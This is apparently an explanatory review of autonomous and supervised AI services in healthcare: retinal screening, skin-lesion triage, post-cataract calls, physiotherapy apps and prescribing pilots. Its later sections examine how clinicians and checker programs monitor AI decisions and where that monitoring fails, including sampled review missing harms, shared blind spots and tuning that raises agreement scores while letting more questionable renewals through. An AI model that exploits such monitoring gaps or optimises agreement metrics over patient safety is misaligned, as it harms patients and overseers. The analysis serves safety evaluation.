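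The *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics, none with a history of retinopathy. It compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin, which graded a fuller set of images of the same eyes, including a scan of the retina's layers, on an established severity scale. This was a better standard than one doctor's opinion. The software detected 87.2% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. Both figures exceeded the targets set in advance, 85% and 82.5%, but the plausible range for the first was 81.8% to 91.2%, so its true value could be below the target. The software obtained a usable image from 96.1% of patients.

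In the trial, 23.8% of patients had more than mild retinopathy. At that rate, the software would refer about 279 of every 1,000 patients with usable images, including about 71 whose retinopathy was mild or absent. It would clear the other 721, including about 30 with more than mild retinopathy. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so the next annual screening may catch a missed case if the patient returns.

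The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used the system. It has accepted liability by contract, which the review calls exceptional. It has also developed a version for a cheaper, handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina. The original trial can't show that the software works as well on these images, so the company paid for a new study at eight practices in 2023, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. Competitors have autonomous systems too. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of one called AEYE-DS, with over 1,200 patients. Many of the authors work for the manufacturer of AEYE-DS.

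### Suspected skin cancer

DERM, from the company Skin Analytics, assesses moles and other skin lesions after a family doctor has urgently referred the patient for suspected cancer. Only about 6% of these referrals in the UK turn out to be cancer, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use.

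A trained healthcare assistant, nurse or photographer takes a magnified picture of the lesion with a smartphone and a special lens. DERM assigns the lesion to one of seven categories, from benign to melanoma, and chooses the more serious category if the lesion has features of two. If it labels the lesion cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case remotely and decides what to do. If it labels the lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway and receives the result with advice on when to seek further care. DERM is only for adults and cannot assess lesions under hair, on the palms or soles, around the nails or on mucous membranes. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible.

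Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes DERM as authorised to make decisions about skin cancer "without oversight", but hospitals don't necessarily use it that way. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* suggests that a site start with a "second read", in which a clinician also reviews the case, and move to autonomous use once it is confident in how the system works locally. One hospital may therefore have a dermatologist check every discharge while another leaves most unchecked.

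The evidence that DERM finds cancers is fairly good. In one study of ordinary use, it detected 94.0% of cancers, compared with 97.0% for dermatologists working from images. In another, it detected 96.0%, compared with 93.8% for dermatologists who saw patients in person. The plausible ranges overlapped in both studies, but neither study tested whether the methods were equivalent. The second study also used a single dermatologist's diagnosis as the correct answer for lesions that had not been biopsied.

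DERM's ability to recognise harmless lesions is less certain. It correctly cleared 73.3% of them in the first study, about the same as dermatologists working from images, but only 45.0% in the second, compared with 77.4% for dermatologists in person. At two NHS trusts, clinicians doing the second read overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM recommended. A cautious reviewer may overturn a discharge just to see the lesion again, so an overturned discharge doesn't mean the patient had cancer.

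NICE's figures allow a rough estimate of what the second read achieves. Suppose 1,000 eligible people each have one lesion, and 60 have cancer.

| | DERM alone | DERM with a second read |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 57 (95%) | About 59 (98%) |
| Cancers missed | 3 | About 1 |
| People discharged | About 400 | About 200 to 240 |
| Discharges a clinician reads | None | About 400 |

The first column assumes that DERM clears 42% of harmless lesions, the figure in the company's economic model. The second read finds about two more cancers. Skin Analytics charges £17 for its own dermatologist to review a case, so 400 reviews would cost £6,800, which seems modest for two cancers. The larger drawback is that 160 to 200 more people stay on the urgent pathway, and the reason for using DERM was to take people off it.

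NICE allows NHS services to use DERM for three years while they collect more evidence. The company must confirm each year that they are collecting it, services must monitor accuracy regularly, and a clinician must review the results of patients with black or brown skin. One of the two studies above included no people with black skin, and in the other they made up 1%. The company's recent data shows no missed cancers in people with darker skin, but the numbers are small. Collecting more data will be slow, because fewer than 0.5% of British skin cancer diagnoses are in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups. People in these groups are also more likely to have lesions on the palms and soles, which DERM can't assess.

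A benign label may still leave the patient without a diagnosis. Someone referred for suspected cancer may have a painful inflammatory condition that a dermatologist would recognise and treat at the first appointment. DERM can take this patient off the urgent list, but they may then have to join the routine one. NICE therefore wants evidence on whether DERM frees dermatologists' time overall or only moves patients between queues. Its committee at first recommended further research instead of use in the NHS. The later recommendation was conditional, and NICE kept it when it updated the guidance in March 2026.

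### Telephone calls after cataract surgery

Ufonia's Dora telephones patients three to four weeks after routine cataract surgery, which replaces the eye's clouded lens. It asks about redness, pain, vision problems, flashing lights and floaters (specks that drift across the field of view), then recommends discharge or review. Patients need only a telephone.

In *Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant* (2024), Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues tested Dora at hospitals in London and Oxford. An ophthalmologist listened to each of the 202 calls live and decided whether the patient needed review, without seeing Dora's decision. Dora flagged 94% of the patients the ophthalmologist wanted to review and cleared 86% of the rest. Four patients whom Dora would have discharged got a call back because the ophthalmologist disagreed, and none needed further review.

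These figures measure agreement with a doctor who heard the same answers, so the patients' later records are more informative. Of the 117 patients whom Dora recommended for discharge, 11 (9%) later had an unexpected change in their care, such as new eye drops or an extra clinic visit. The ophthalmologist had also recommended discharge for all 11, so replacing Dora with a doctor on the telephone would not have helped them.

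Wanten, Bauer and colleagues (2025) made a stronger comparison in a Dutch study, *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*. Patients had a Dora call in the day before a full eye examination four weeks after cataract surgery. Among 98 patients, Dora missed four who needed a change in care. Three had no symptoms, and the doctor found the inflammation only by examining the eye with a slit lamp, a microscope with a bright beam. The fourth had double vision caused by a problem in the other eye.

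The same study also compared Dora with an ordinary telephone consultation a week after surgery. The reported sensitivity of 100% is based on one patient, the only one of 87 whom the clinician considered a concern. Dora also flagged 50 of the other 86. Its designers had made it cautious by counting missing information, or a question it couldn't answer, as a possible concern. But its procedure for unclear answers caused errors. Two patients told Dora that they had floaters, but it failed to register their answers and asked again. Both then said no, and Dora recorded that they had none.

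Ufonia employees co-authored both studies, and both teams selected straightforward patients. The British study, for example, excluded people with hearing impairment, cognitive difficulties or limited English, who are probably the most likely to have trouble with an automated call.

Accounts of how Dora works in practice conflict. *Ufonia*, a June 2025 profile by the NHS innovation programme SBRI Healthcare, says Dora autonomously manages up to 70% of cataract follow-ups. But Sevgi, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*, write that in current NHS use Dora produces a pass or fail recommendation "for clinician review", which suggests that a clinician makes the decision after the automated call. Perhaps the clinician only glances at the report when a patient passes, but a clinician would still be in the loop. The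 second account is probably more reliable because it is more recent and more specific, and Ufonia employees helped to write it.

According to the profile, Dora has carried out more than 75,000 consultations across 16 NHS trusts and regions. Oxford University Hospitals has made an updated version its default assessment after cataract surgery. Whether Dora improves safety depends on what it replaces. At the time of the British study, Oxford discharged routine patients on the day of surgery and told them to see an optometrist after six weeks, so a call from Dora was an additional check. At the London hospital, Dora would replace an in-person examination, which can detect inflammation that causes no symptoms. The researchers' estimated saving of £35.18 in staff costs per patient applies only to the London hospital.

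### Physiotherapy by app

Flok Health's app treats back pain and sciatica, which is pain that runs down the leg from an irritated nerve. Patients can refer themselves or be referred by a GP. In a "video appointment", the app plays recordings of a real physiotherapist, choosing what to show based on the patient's answers. It assesses patients and treats them with exercises, education and coaching, whereas DERM and LumineticsCore only decide where patients should go next.

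The service has grown quickly. NHS Lothian's *UK's first AI physio clinic trialled by NHS to tackle wait times* (2024) describes pilots in 2023 with more than 1,000 NHS staff. In a 12-week pilot that began in February 2025, more than 2,500 patients in Cambridgeshire and Peterborough used the app (Health Tech World, *England's first AI-run NHS physio clinic halves back pain waiting list*, 2025). By February 2026, the service covered 11 NHS areas with more than 2.4 million people (Digital Health, *AI physiotherapy clinic expands across 11 NHS regions*, 2026).

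The main published result of the Cambridgeshire pilot is shorter waits. Healthcare Management's *AI physiotherapy clinic expands across 11 NHS regions* reports that waiting lists for back pain more than halved, and that waiting times for all muscle and joint conditions fell by 44% in less than ten weeks. Shorter waits matter to people in pain and free physiotherapists for patients with other problems. But a waiting list shrinks as soon as patients move to an app, whether or not their backs improve. Many people with back pain also recover without treatment, so only a comparison with similar patients who had ordinary physiotherapy or no treatment could show how much the app helps.

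It is unclear how often a clinician takes part. Smith-Garrett (2026), in *NHS Lothian Trial AI Digital Back Pain Clinic*, calls the service the first autonomous pathway for back pain in the UK. According to a contract notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, Flok will "fully manage" eligible patients on behalf of the local NHS trust. That frees the trust's physiotherapists from these cases, but Flok could employ its own clinicians to review them or take escalations. Whether a clinician is involved matters because back pain occasionally comes from pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine, which can cause permanent incontinence without urgent surgery. A patient with new numbness around the groin needs to go to hospital that day, so the app has to screen for this symptom.

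### Programmes that a clinician prescribes

Prescription digital therapeutics are software programmes that a patient can get only from a clinician and then uses largely alone. Examples include Rejoyn, for symptoms of major depression, and reSET-O, for opioid addiction. *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care* cites these products and several prescribed apps in Germany as evidence that software can safely work without supervision when it follows a fixed protocol.

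Nobody can review in advance everything an open-ended chatbot might write, and a trial tests only a sample of it. With a fixed programme, a regulator can inspect every lesson, and a trial tests the same lessons that later patients will receive. The paper does cite a randomised trial in which a fully generative chatbot significantly improved symptoms of depression and anxiety, but it calls such results preliminary and questions whether people will keep using chatbots for long enough.

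The paper concedes that its recommendation, clinician-managed use of chatbots, could just move the bottleneck from therapists to care coordinators, who are often already overstretched. Fixed programmes don't remove the need for human help either. A patient whose depression worsens halfway through can finish every lesson without anyone noticing, unless the programme checks her symptoms and alerts someone.

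### The "AI doctor" in Saudi Arabia

The Chinese company Synyi AI opened a pilot clinic in the Al-Ahsa region of Saudi Arabia in April 2025 with Almoosa Health Group, a local hospital company. Patients describe their symptoms on a tablet to an AI system called "Dr. Hua", which asks follow-up questions, analyses X-rays and heart tracings that human assistants have taken, and proposes a diagnosis and treatment. The pilot covered about 30 respiratory conditions, including asthma and sore throats.

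The AI clinic in Saudi Arabia had a clinician in the loop, although Business Standard's *World's first AI-powered clinic opens in Saudi Arabia* describes its system as diagnosing and prescribing autonomously. That article also says human doctors give the final sign-off, and The Decoder's *A Tencent-backed startup has brought an AI doctor to the clinic* reports that a physician reviews and signs the treatment plans. EnterpriseAM, relaying a Bloomberg report, adds that the doctor signs without seeing the patient, though doctors are on standby for emergencies. A doctor who has not seen the patient can catch a poor choice of medicine but would struggle to notice that the software had misunderstood the patient. The company intended the pilot to produce data for regulatory approval, so the launch is not evidence that the system is safe.

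### Comparing bounded tasks with a general consultation

The single-task services have some or all of four features that make it easier to leave a clinician out: a narrow group of patients, a fixed set of outputs, a standard for checking those outputs, and referral of certain patients to a human.

| Service | Patients | Output | Standard for checking it | Exit to a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore | Adults with diabetes | Refer or not | Expert grading of fuller images | Eye specialist after a positive result |
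| DERM | Adults with an urgent referral and an eligible lesion | One of seven categories | Biopsy or a dermatologist's diagnosis | Dermatologist if cancer or pre-cancer is suspected |
| Dora | Adults after routine cataract surgery | Pass or fail | Eye examination | Clinician who reviews the report |
| Flok Health | People with back pain or sciatica | Exercises, education and coaching | Patients' own reports | Unclear |
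| Rejoyn | People with depression and a prescription | Fixed programme | Symptom questionnaires | Prescribing clinician |
| General consultation by a language model | Anyone with any complaint | Free text | Depends on the complaint | Only if the service provides one |

A general consultation doesn't automatically have any of these features. A developer could hire clinicians to take escalated cases, but the software would still have to recognise which cases to escalate. When uncertain, DERM and the Dutch version of Dora choose the more serious category or treat a missing answer as a concern. This crude approach works when the software has only a few questions to settle. A general service that used it might escalate most of its patients, since almost any complaint leaves some uncertainty.

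A developer could also restrict the output. In the version of Dora that Ufonia is preparing for speakers of ten other languages, a language model will hold the conversation, but a fixed algorithm will still decide between pass and fail. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *AI Trial Expands Patient Access with Multilingual Clinical Consultations* describes a planned trial in which all 800 patients will have their usual in-person appointment after the call. Dora's design is promising because patients can speak freely and the decision rule can still be inspected, but it requires the developer to know in advance which symptoms matter. A general service would need such rules for every complaint, which is roughly what the designers of the older symptom checkers attempted.

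The lack of a standard for judging diagnoses is harder to fix. In the Boston clinic study, about half of the final diagnoses had not been confirmed by a test. Flok has a similar problem with back pain, so narrowing the patient population doesn't guarantee a good standard. Researchers could instead measure whether patients recover, but they would need enough patients with each illness, including the rare and dangerous ones. NICE still considers the evidence for DERM too limited for some groups of patients, even though DERM does only one task and has data on more than 85,000 lesions.

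Narrowing the population helps most, but it turns the general consultation into another single-task service. Nolla's software, for example, treats only acne. A company could offer hundreds of such services, each with its own evidence, but someone would have to decide which one a patient needs. In most of the services above, a clinician has already made that decision. A GP suspected skin cancer, a surgeon operated on a cataract, or a doctor diagnosed diabetes or prescribed a programme for depression. The exception is patients who refer themselves to Flok, who have to judge for themselves that their back pain is ordinary. A general consultation starts before anyone has made this decision, with a patient who may know only that she is tired and short of breath.

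## Clinical supervision before, after and by sample

A general consultation begins before any clinician has judged the case, so a service that automates one may want a clinician to check the software's decisions. Approval before a decision takes effect can stop an error, review afterwards can only correct it, and review of a sample mostly measures how often errors occur.

How much a delay in review matters depends on how soon the harm could occur. If the software prescribes an antibiotic to a patient who is allergic to it, she may take the first tablet within the hour, so a review the next morning would be too late. If it wrongly renews an anticoagulant for 90 days, a serious bleed could happen on any of those days, so most of the risk remains when a reviewer opens the file. The table below shows the second case, assuming that the harm is equally likely on each of the 90 days, that reviewers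 recognise every error they read, and that they can reach the patient immediately.

| Form of review | Share of the harm it could prevent |
|---|---|
| Every case, before the pharmacy receives it | 100% |
| Every case, the next day | 99% |
| Every case, once a week | 96% |
| One case in ten, once a month | 8% |

When a harm develops slowly, clinicians can review every case a week late with little loss of protection, but reviewing only one case in ten loses most of it. Utah's prescribing pilots would therefore lose far more protection by moving to sampling than by the earlier move from approving each prescription beforehand to reviewing every one afterwards.

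### Advice that waits for a physician

The most cautious arrangement has a doctor follow each conversation as it happens. Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, comes close to this. A general practitioner must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes, and can edit a reply or take over. This requires a doctor to be available whenever patients are typing. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested an alternative in which the doctor reads the case later, and the patient gets no individual advice until then.

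Their system, g-AMIE (for "guardrailed-AMIE"), is a version of the Google chatbot in the Boston clinic study. It takes a history, forms a provisional list of diagnoses and asks questions to narrow it, but it is not allowed to offer a diagnosis or recommend tests or treatment. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, it replied that it could not discuss specific possibilities. After the conversation, it drafts a medical note and a message to the patient. A physician reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

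The researchers chose 60 conditions, and a laboratory that specialises in clinical skills examinations wrote a scenario for each. Actors played each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 physicians who were fairly new to independent practice, and once with one of ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants, who often work under a doctor's supervision. The human clinicians also had to withhold advice. Twenty more experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who had taken the history, and 19 others graded the results.

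| Measure | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with no individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| First-ranked diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Graders rated the overall result favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

g-AMIE also asked about more of the red-flag symptoms on each scenario's list, 64.2% against 40.0% and 51.7% for the two human groups. But the comparison with humans is not very fair. Physicians normally discuss a diagnosis while they take a history, and these ones had no training in holding it back or in working by text. Vedadi and colleagues accept that the study probably underestimates clinicians. The findings about the reviewers are more useful, because a real service would ask its doctors to do much the same job.

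Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% of the time that physicians needed for a complete text consultation in an earlier study. A doctor with time for 30 consultations could therefore review about 50 cases. This saving is modest for a company that hopes to treat many thousands of patients. g-AMIE's notes were longer than the humans' and took slightly longer to review, and in interviews the reviewers described the work as demanding.

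The reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to edit half of g-AMIE's treatment plans, often to add an important test or send the patient to a higher level of care. Yet the graders found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or the plans after editing. The edits improved diagnostic quality in 6.7% of g-AMIE's cases and reduced it in 21.7%. The reviewers accepted 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, but the graders thought the reviewer had made the right decision in only half the cases. The graders' objections were mostly to the editing.

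This could mean that approval adds little, or that the graders' standard was unreliable. Vedadi and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Reviewers sometimes wrote for the patient, sometimes for the next doctor and sometimes for billing, and the graders may have had a different reader in mind. A reviewer who shortened a long list of diagnoses could have lost marks for it. The study does not show how much a physician's approval improves care, even though this kind of service depends on that approval.

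### Whether reviewers notice errors

Approval protects the patient only if the reviewer notices the error, and automation bias makes that less likely. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot. The group given flawed suggestions did significantly worse, although its members were free to ignore the advice.

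A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce the problem. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained serious planted errors. One group also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating of the recommendation's likely accuracy. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9, which suggests that physicians without the warnings were making avoidable mistakes. Some of the gain may have come from green lights that encouraged physicians to trust correct recommendations, so the figure does not measure how many errors the warnings exposed.

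The largest effects come from an older experiment with X-rays rather than language models. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. The review warns against applying these figures to ordinary practice. For example, software that was wrong in 30% of cases would probably lose its users' trust. But a reviewer who meets one error in several hundred cases has less reason to stay alert than these radiologists did.

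Physicians can also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked on written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. Physicians with access often did not use the model's better answers. A reviewer can therefore make a service worse by overruling correct decisions, as may have happened with some of the edits to g-AMIE's diagnoses.

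There is also evidence that review works. Vedadi and colleagues report that the reviewers consistently corrected false statements in g-AMIE's notes, which were about as common as in the human clinicians' notes. One of the corrected errors could have been serious, because g-AMIE had missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so had ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Reviewers of other systems did not approve everything either. In Utah, physicians questioned 9% of the renewals that Doctronic's software recommended, and at two NHS trusts, clinicians overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM recommended.

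*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some patients used a chatbot called PreA before seeing a doctor. The researchers tested whether a statistical classifier could tell the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from the notes of those who did not, and it did little better than chance. The two groups also did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The paper calls this compelling evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's content. That seems too strong, because the notes would also look alike if the doctors had accepted mostly sensible suggestions that they would have reached anyway. The researchers did not plant errors to see whether the doctors would catch them. These doctors also took their own histories and examined their patients, which someone approving a queue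 of online requests cannot do.

The two sets of results are compatible if how well review works depends largely on what the reviewer can check. g-AMIE's reviewers could compare the note with the transcript beside it. A reviewer has less to check a plausible but wrong diagnosis against, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. The software's explanations do not reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong answer. If the decisive fact is missing, such as an old kidney result, the reviewer can at most notice the gap and ask about it.

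A service could measure how often its physicians catch errors by planting known errors among the cases they review and blocking those cases from reaching a pharmacy. If reviewers caught 18 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate would plausibly lie between 70% and 97%. That range is wide, but it would be better evidence than their approval rate.

### What a clean record can establish

If physicians review 250 cases and find no serious error, the true error rate could still be above zero, since 250 safe cases in a row can happen by luck. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. Statisticians therefore call 1.2% the upper 95% bound. For *n* cases the bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

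| Cases with no serious error | Upper 95% bound | Serious errors in 10,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The software may be much safer than the bound suggests, but this cannot be established from the record. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognise every serious error. If they catch only half, the bound for 250 cases doubles to 2.4%. Strictly speaking, the count should restart after any software change that could affect the system's decisions.

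The bound applies to the overall mix of patients in the record, and the bound for a rare group may be much higher. If only 20 of the 250 patients were taking an anticoagulant, the bound for that group would be about 14%. This is the strongest argument for Utah's decision to count Doctronic's prescriptions separately for each group of medicines.

Agreement rates have a similar margin of error. Agreement in 95 of 100 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 89% to 98%. Nolla needs at least 95% agreement to leave its first stage, which covers 100 patients. Software with a true agreement rate of 92% would pass about 18% of the time, and software at 90% about 6%. A larger trial would let fewer weak systems through, but physicians would have to approve every case for longer, at the company's expense.

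Sampled review can also miss the harmful cases entirely. If the software makes five harmful decisions in a month and physicians read a random 10% of cases, each harmful decision has a 90% chance of escaping review, and the chance that all five escape is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If this continues, the chance that physicians have still seen none falls to 21% after three months and 4% after six, by which time 30 patients have received a harmful decision. On average, the first harmful decision physicians read is the tenth one the software makes.

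Sampling can reveal a recurring fault, but only slowly. It does very little for patients harmed in the meantime, and it will probably miss a fault that affects one patient a year.

A company can make better use of the same number of reviews if it knows which cases are most dangerous. For example, a service might handle 2,000 renewals a month, 100 of them for anticoagulants, and have enough physicians to review 200. It could review all the anticoagulant renewals and a random 100 of the rest. An error in one of the other renewals would then have about a 5% chance of review, instead of the 10% it would have if all 200 were chosen at random. The company still needs the random sample because its list of dangerous cases may be wrong.

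### Agreement when most requests deserve approval

Suppose a careful physician would approve 95 of every 100 renewal requests. Software that approved all 100 without reading them would agree with the physician 95% of the time, enough to meet Nolla's agreement threshold, but it would also approve the five requests the physician would have stopped. The agreement rate alone does not guard against such errors, though Nolla's separate rule against missed hard stops guards against some of them.

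Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of agreement that corrects for chance. It is calculated by subtracting the agreement expected if the two parties had decided independently from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by the largest possible improvement on chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Percentages that Fierce Healthcare reports from Utah allow a rough estimate of kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, between Doctronic and physicians. Of every 100 requests, the software recommended renewing 72, and physicians agreed with 91% of those, or 65.5. It escalated the other 28, and physicians agreed with 69% of those, or 19.3. Overall agreement was therefore 84.8%. Physicians would have renewed 74.2 of the 100 themselves, including 8.7 that the software escalated. With renewal rates of 72% and 74.2%, chance alone would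 produce 60.6% agreement. Kappa is then (84.8 − 60.6) / (100 − 60.6), or about 0.61.

This estimate assumes that a physician who called an escalation "overly cautious" would have renewed the prescription, and that one who asked for more information would not have. It also treats each review as one case, although a summary quoted by Human Progress describes the 69% as a share of "physician reviews". Counting the one-sided second opinions on disputed renewals would raise kappa to about 0.71.

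A kappa of 0.61 is respectable, and the software clearly does more than approve every request. For safety, though, a more useful measure than kappa or the 91% agreement is how often the software recommended renewal when the first physician wanted more information. This happened in 6.5 of every 100 requests, or about one in four of the 25.8 in which the physician wanted more information. Not all of these were mistakes, since the second physicians usually sided with the software.

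Even kappa can improve after the wrong change. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medicines after reviewers found some escalations overly cautious. Suppose that tuning turned ten of the 28 escalations into renewals, and physicians had considered seven of those escalations unnecessary and three right. Kappa could rise even though the system would no longer escalate three cases that physicians thought it should.

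| Per 100 requests | Utah's results | After the invented tuning | Software that renews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | 84.8% | 88.8% | 74.2% |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Renewals recommended when a physician wanted more information | 6.5 | 9.5 | 25.8 |

Agreement and kappa both improve, while the number of questionable renewals rises by almost half. Both measures give equal weight to an unnecessary appointment and an unsafe renewal. A regulator deciding whether the software is ready for less supervision would do better to set a separate limit for each kind of error.

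### Who reviews, and what they see first

Doctronic's own physicians made the judgements behind these figures, and the company saves money when they approve cases quickly. This could influence even honest physicians. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states that it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. An agreement probably cannot fully achieve this, because each escalation takes up a physician's time.

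In March 2026, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* objected that there were no plans for an independent evaluation after launch. In October, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported the arrival of outside evaluators, which largely answers that objection. But in the pilots that diagnose and treat, the evaluators will receive decision logs with the patients' identities removed. Although they have no stake in the result, they will see the same gaps in the logs as the company's physicians and may have no way to look up what later happened to a patient.

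Seeing the software's decision first can also affect a physician's review. A physician who opens a case and reads "renewal recommended" has to decide whether to disagree, rather than what to do. The g-AMIE reviewers did not know whether software or a person had written the draft, but they still read a proposed diagnosis before forming their own. A service could hide the software's decision in a random share of cases until the physician had recorded an independent one. This would take more time, so it would suit an audit better than everyday approval, but it would give a fairer agreement rate than the ones companies currently publish.

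Some disagreement would remain even then, since physicians often disagree with each other. In the Cedars-Sinai study, the physicians who graded both the software and the doctors often disagreed. ACSH's *Is the Chatbot Smarter Than Your Doctor?* reports that nearly 60% of the 199 visits in which the software and the doctor had disagreed needed a third grader. It would be unreasonable to require software to match every physician when no physician could do so. The State of Utah uses agreement between reviewers as the benchmark for agreement with Doctronic's software.

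The benchmark doesn't account for what the disagreements are about, though. Two physicians might differ in 10 of 100 cases, always over whether to renew for 60 days or 90. The software might also differ from each of them in 10 cases, but in three of those because it missed a pregnancy. The disagreement rates would be identical even though only the software was dangerous. Doctronic's own risk ratings for its disagreements with physicians partly address this, and the independent evaluators could start by checking them.

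### Software that checks software

A second program can read every conversation within seconds, which few companies could afford to have physicians do. Doctronic and Hippocratic AI both use language models for this. How well it works depends on what the second program has to judge.

In g-AMIE, a separate guardrail program checks each reply for individual medical advice before the patient sees it, and revises the reply up to three times if it finds any. Graders judged that g-AMIE had definitely given such advice in none of its conversations, compared with 15% of the physicians' conversations and 5% of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They found some doubtful examples from g-AMIE, such as a suggestion that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. Humans also disagree about what counts as individual advice. Three raters who had earlier judged 1,309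 replies from a previous version of AMIE agreed on 80% of them. Still, this is a promising task for a checking program, because all the information needed is in the text of the reply.

Judging whether a renewal is safe is harder, because the answer may depend on something missing from the conversation. If the patient never mentions that she has started taking ibuprofen every day, neither program can take it into account.

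Such a shared blind spot lets through many more errors. Suppose that the main program makes 100 errors and the checker catches 90% of those it can recognise. If it can recognise all of them, 10 remain. If half of the errors come from information that neither program has, the checker catches 45 of the other 50, and 55 remain. Adding a second, equally good checker that works independently would reduce the 10 errors to one in the first case, but the 55 only to about 50 in the second. A company that multiplied the two programs' separate error rates would greatly underestimate the number of errors that reach its patients.

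Programs can also make the same mistakes because they learned from similar text. Using models from different developers may reduce this risk. In the trial with traffic lights, the warnings came from the average rating of three language models from different families, and they helped physicians who were reading ChatGPT's recommendations. But the researchers had planted the errors themselves, in written cases that contained the relevant facts, so the other models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. A model's own error may come from a misleading pattern in widely available medical writing, which models from other companies may also have learned.

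A related problem arises when one AI model grades another. Vedadi and colleagues got the 81.7% accuracy figure by having Google's Gemini score the diagnoses of g-AMIE, which is itself built on Gemini. Human graders in the study also preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses to those of the other groups, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on Gemini. A company that monitored its service only with a related model would lack this human check.

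The most useful checker would have information that the first program lacked, such as recent laboratory results, a new pharmacy record, or the patient's answer to a message a week later. Physicians would also need to read a random sample of the conversations the checker cleared, because nothing else in the system would reveal errors that both programs missed. If they read 1,000 and found no serious error, the upper bound would again be 0.3%, but only for errors that a physician can recognise from the conversation.

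## Measuring patient safety and choosing the comparison

A physician can judge from a conversation whether the software's decision looks sound, but measuring safety requires finding out what happened to the patient afterwards and comparing it with what would have happened under another arrangement. Remote care by clinicians is the natural baseline, since it also harms some patients.

### The safety record of remote care by clinicians

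*Patient safety in remote primary care encounters* (Payne, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) covers 95 safety incidents from the UK, almost all involving telephone calls. Of these, 69 came from complaints to NHS England and 16 from closed compensation claims. The other ten came from the Welsh NHS 111 service and an investigation of COVID-19 telephone advice.

The researchers disguised the cases they published by changing ages and clinical details. In one, a woman who had recently had a caesarean section reported breathlessness, a fast heartbeat and a dry cough. Her GP practice advised a COVID test, and she died the next day from a blood clot in the lung. In another, staff asked a man with chronic lung disease and worsening breathlessness whether it was an emergency. He said no, and died before his appointment, which was two weeks away.

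Clinicians in these cases often asked too few questions, relied on a relative's account, or treated a provisional diagnosis as final. The risk seemed highest for patients with several illnesses, vague symptoms, heart or abdominal emergencies, or difficulty communicating.

Payne and colleagues call such incidents extremely rare because a search going back several years found only 95. Their early fieldwork in 12 general practices also found worries about safety but no actual harm. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but they can't give a rate, because nobody counted the consultations the incidents came from and most of these sources record an incident only if a patient or relative complains or sues. The researchers also could not establish that remote care caused the harm, since some of these patients might have fared no better in person.

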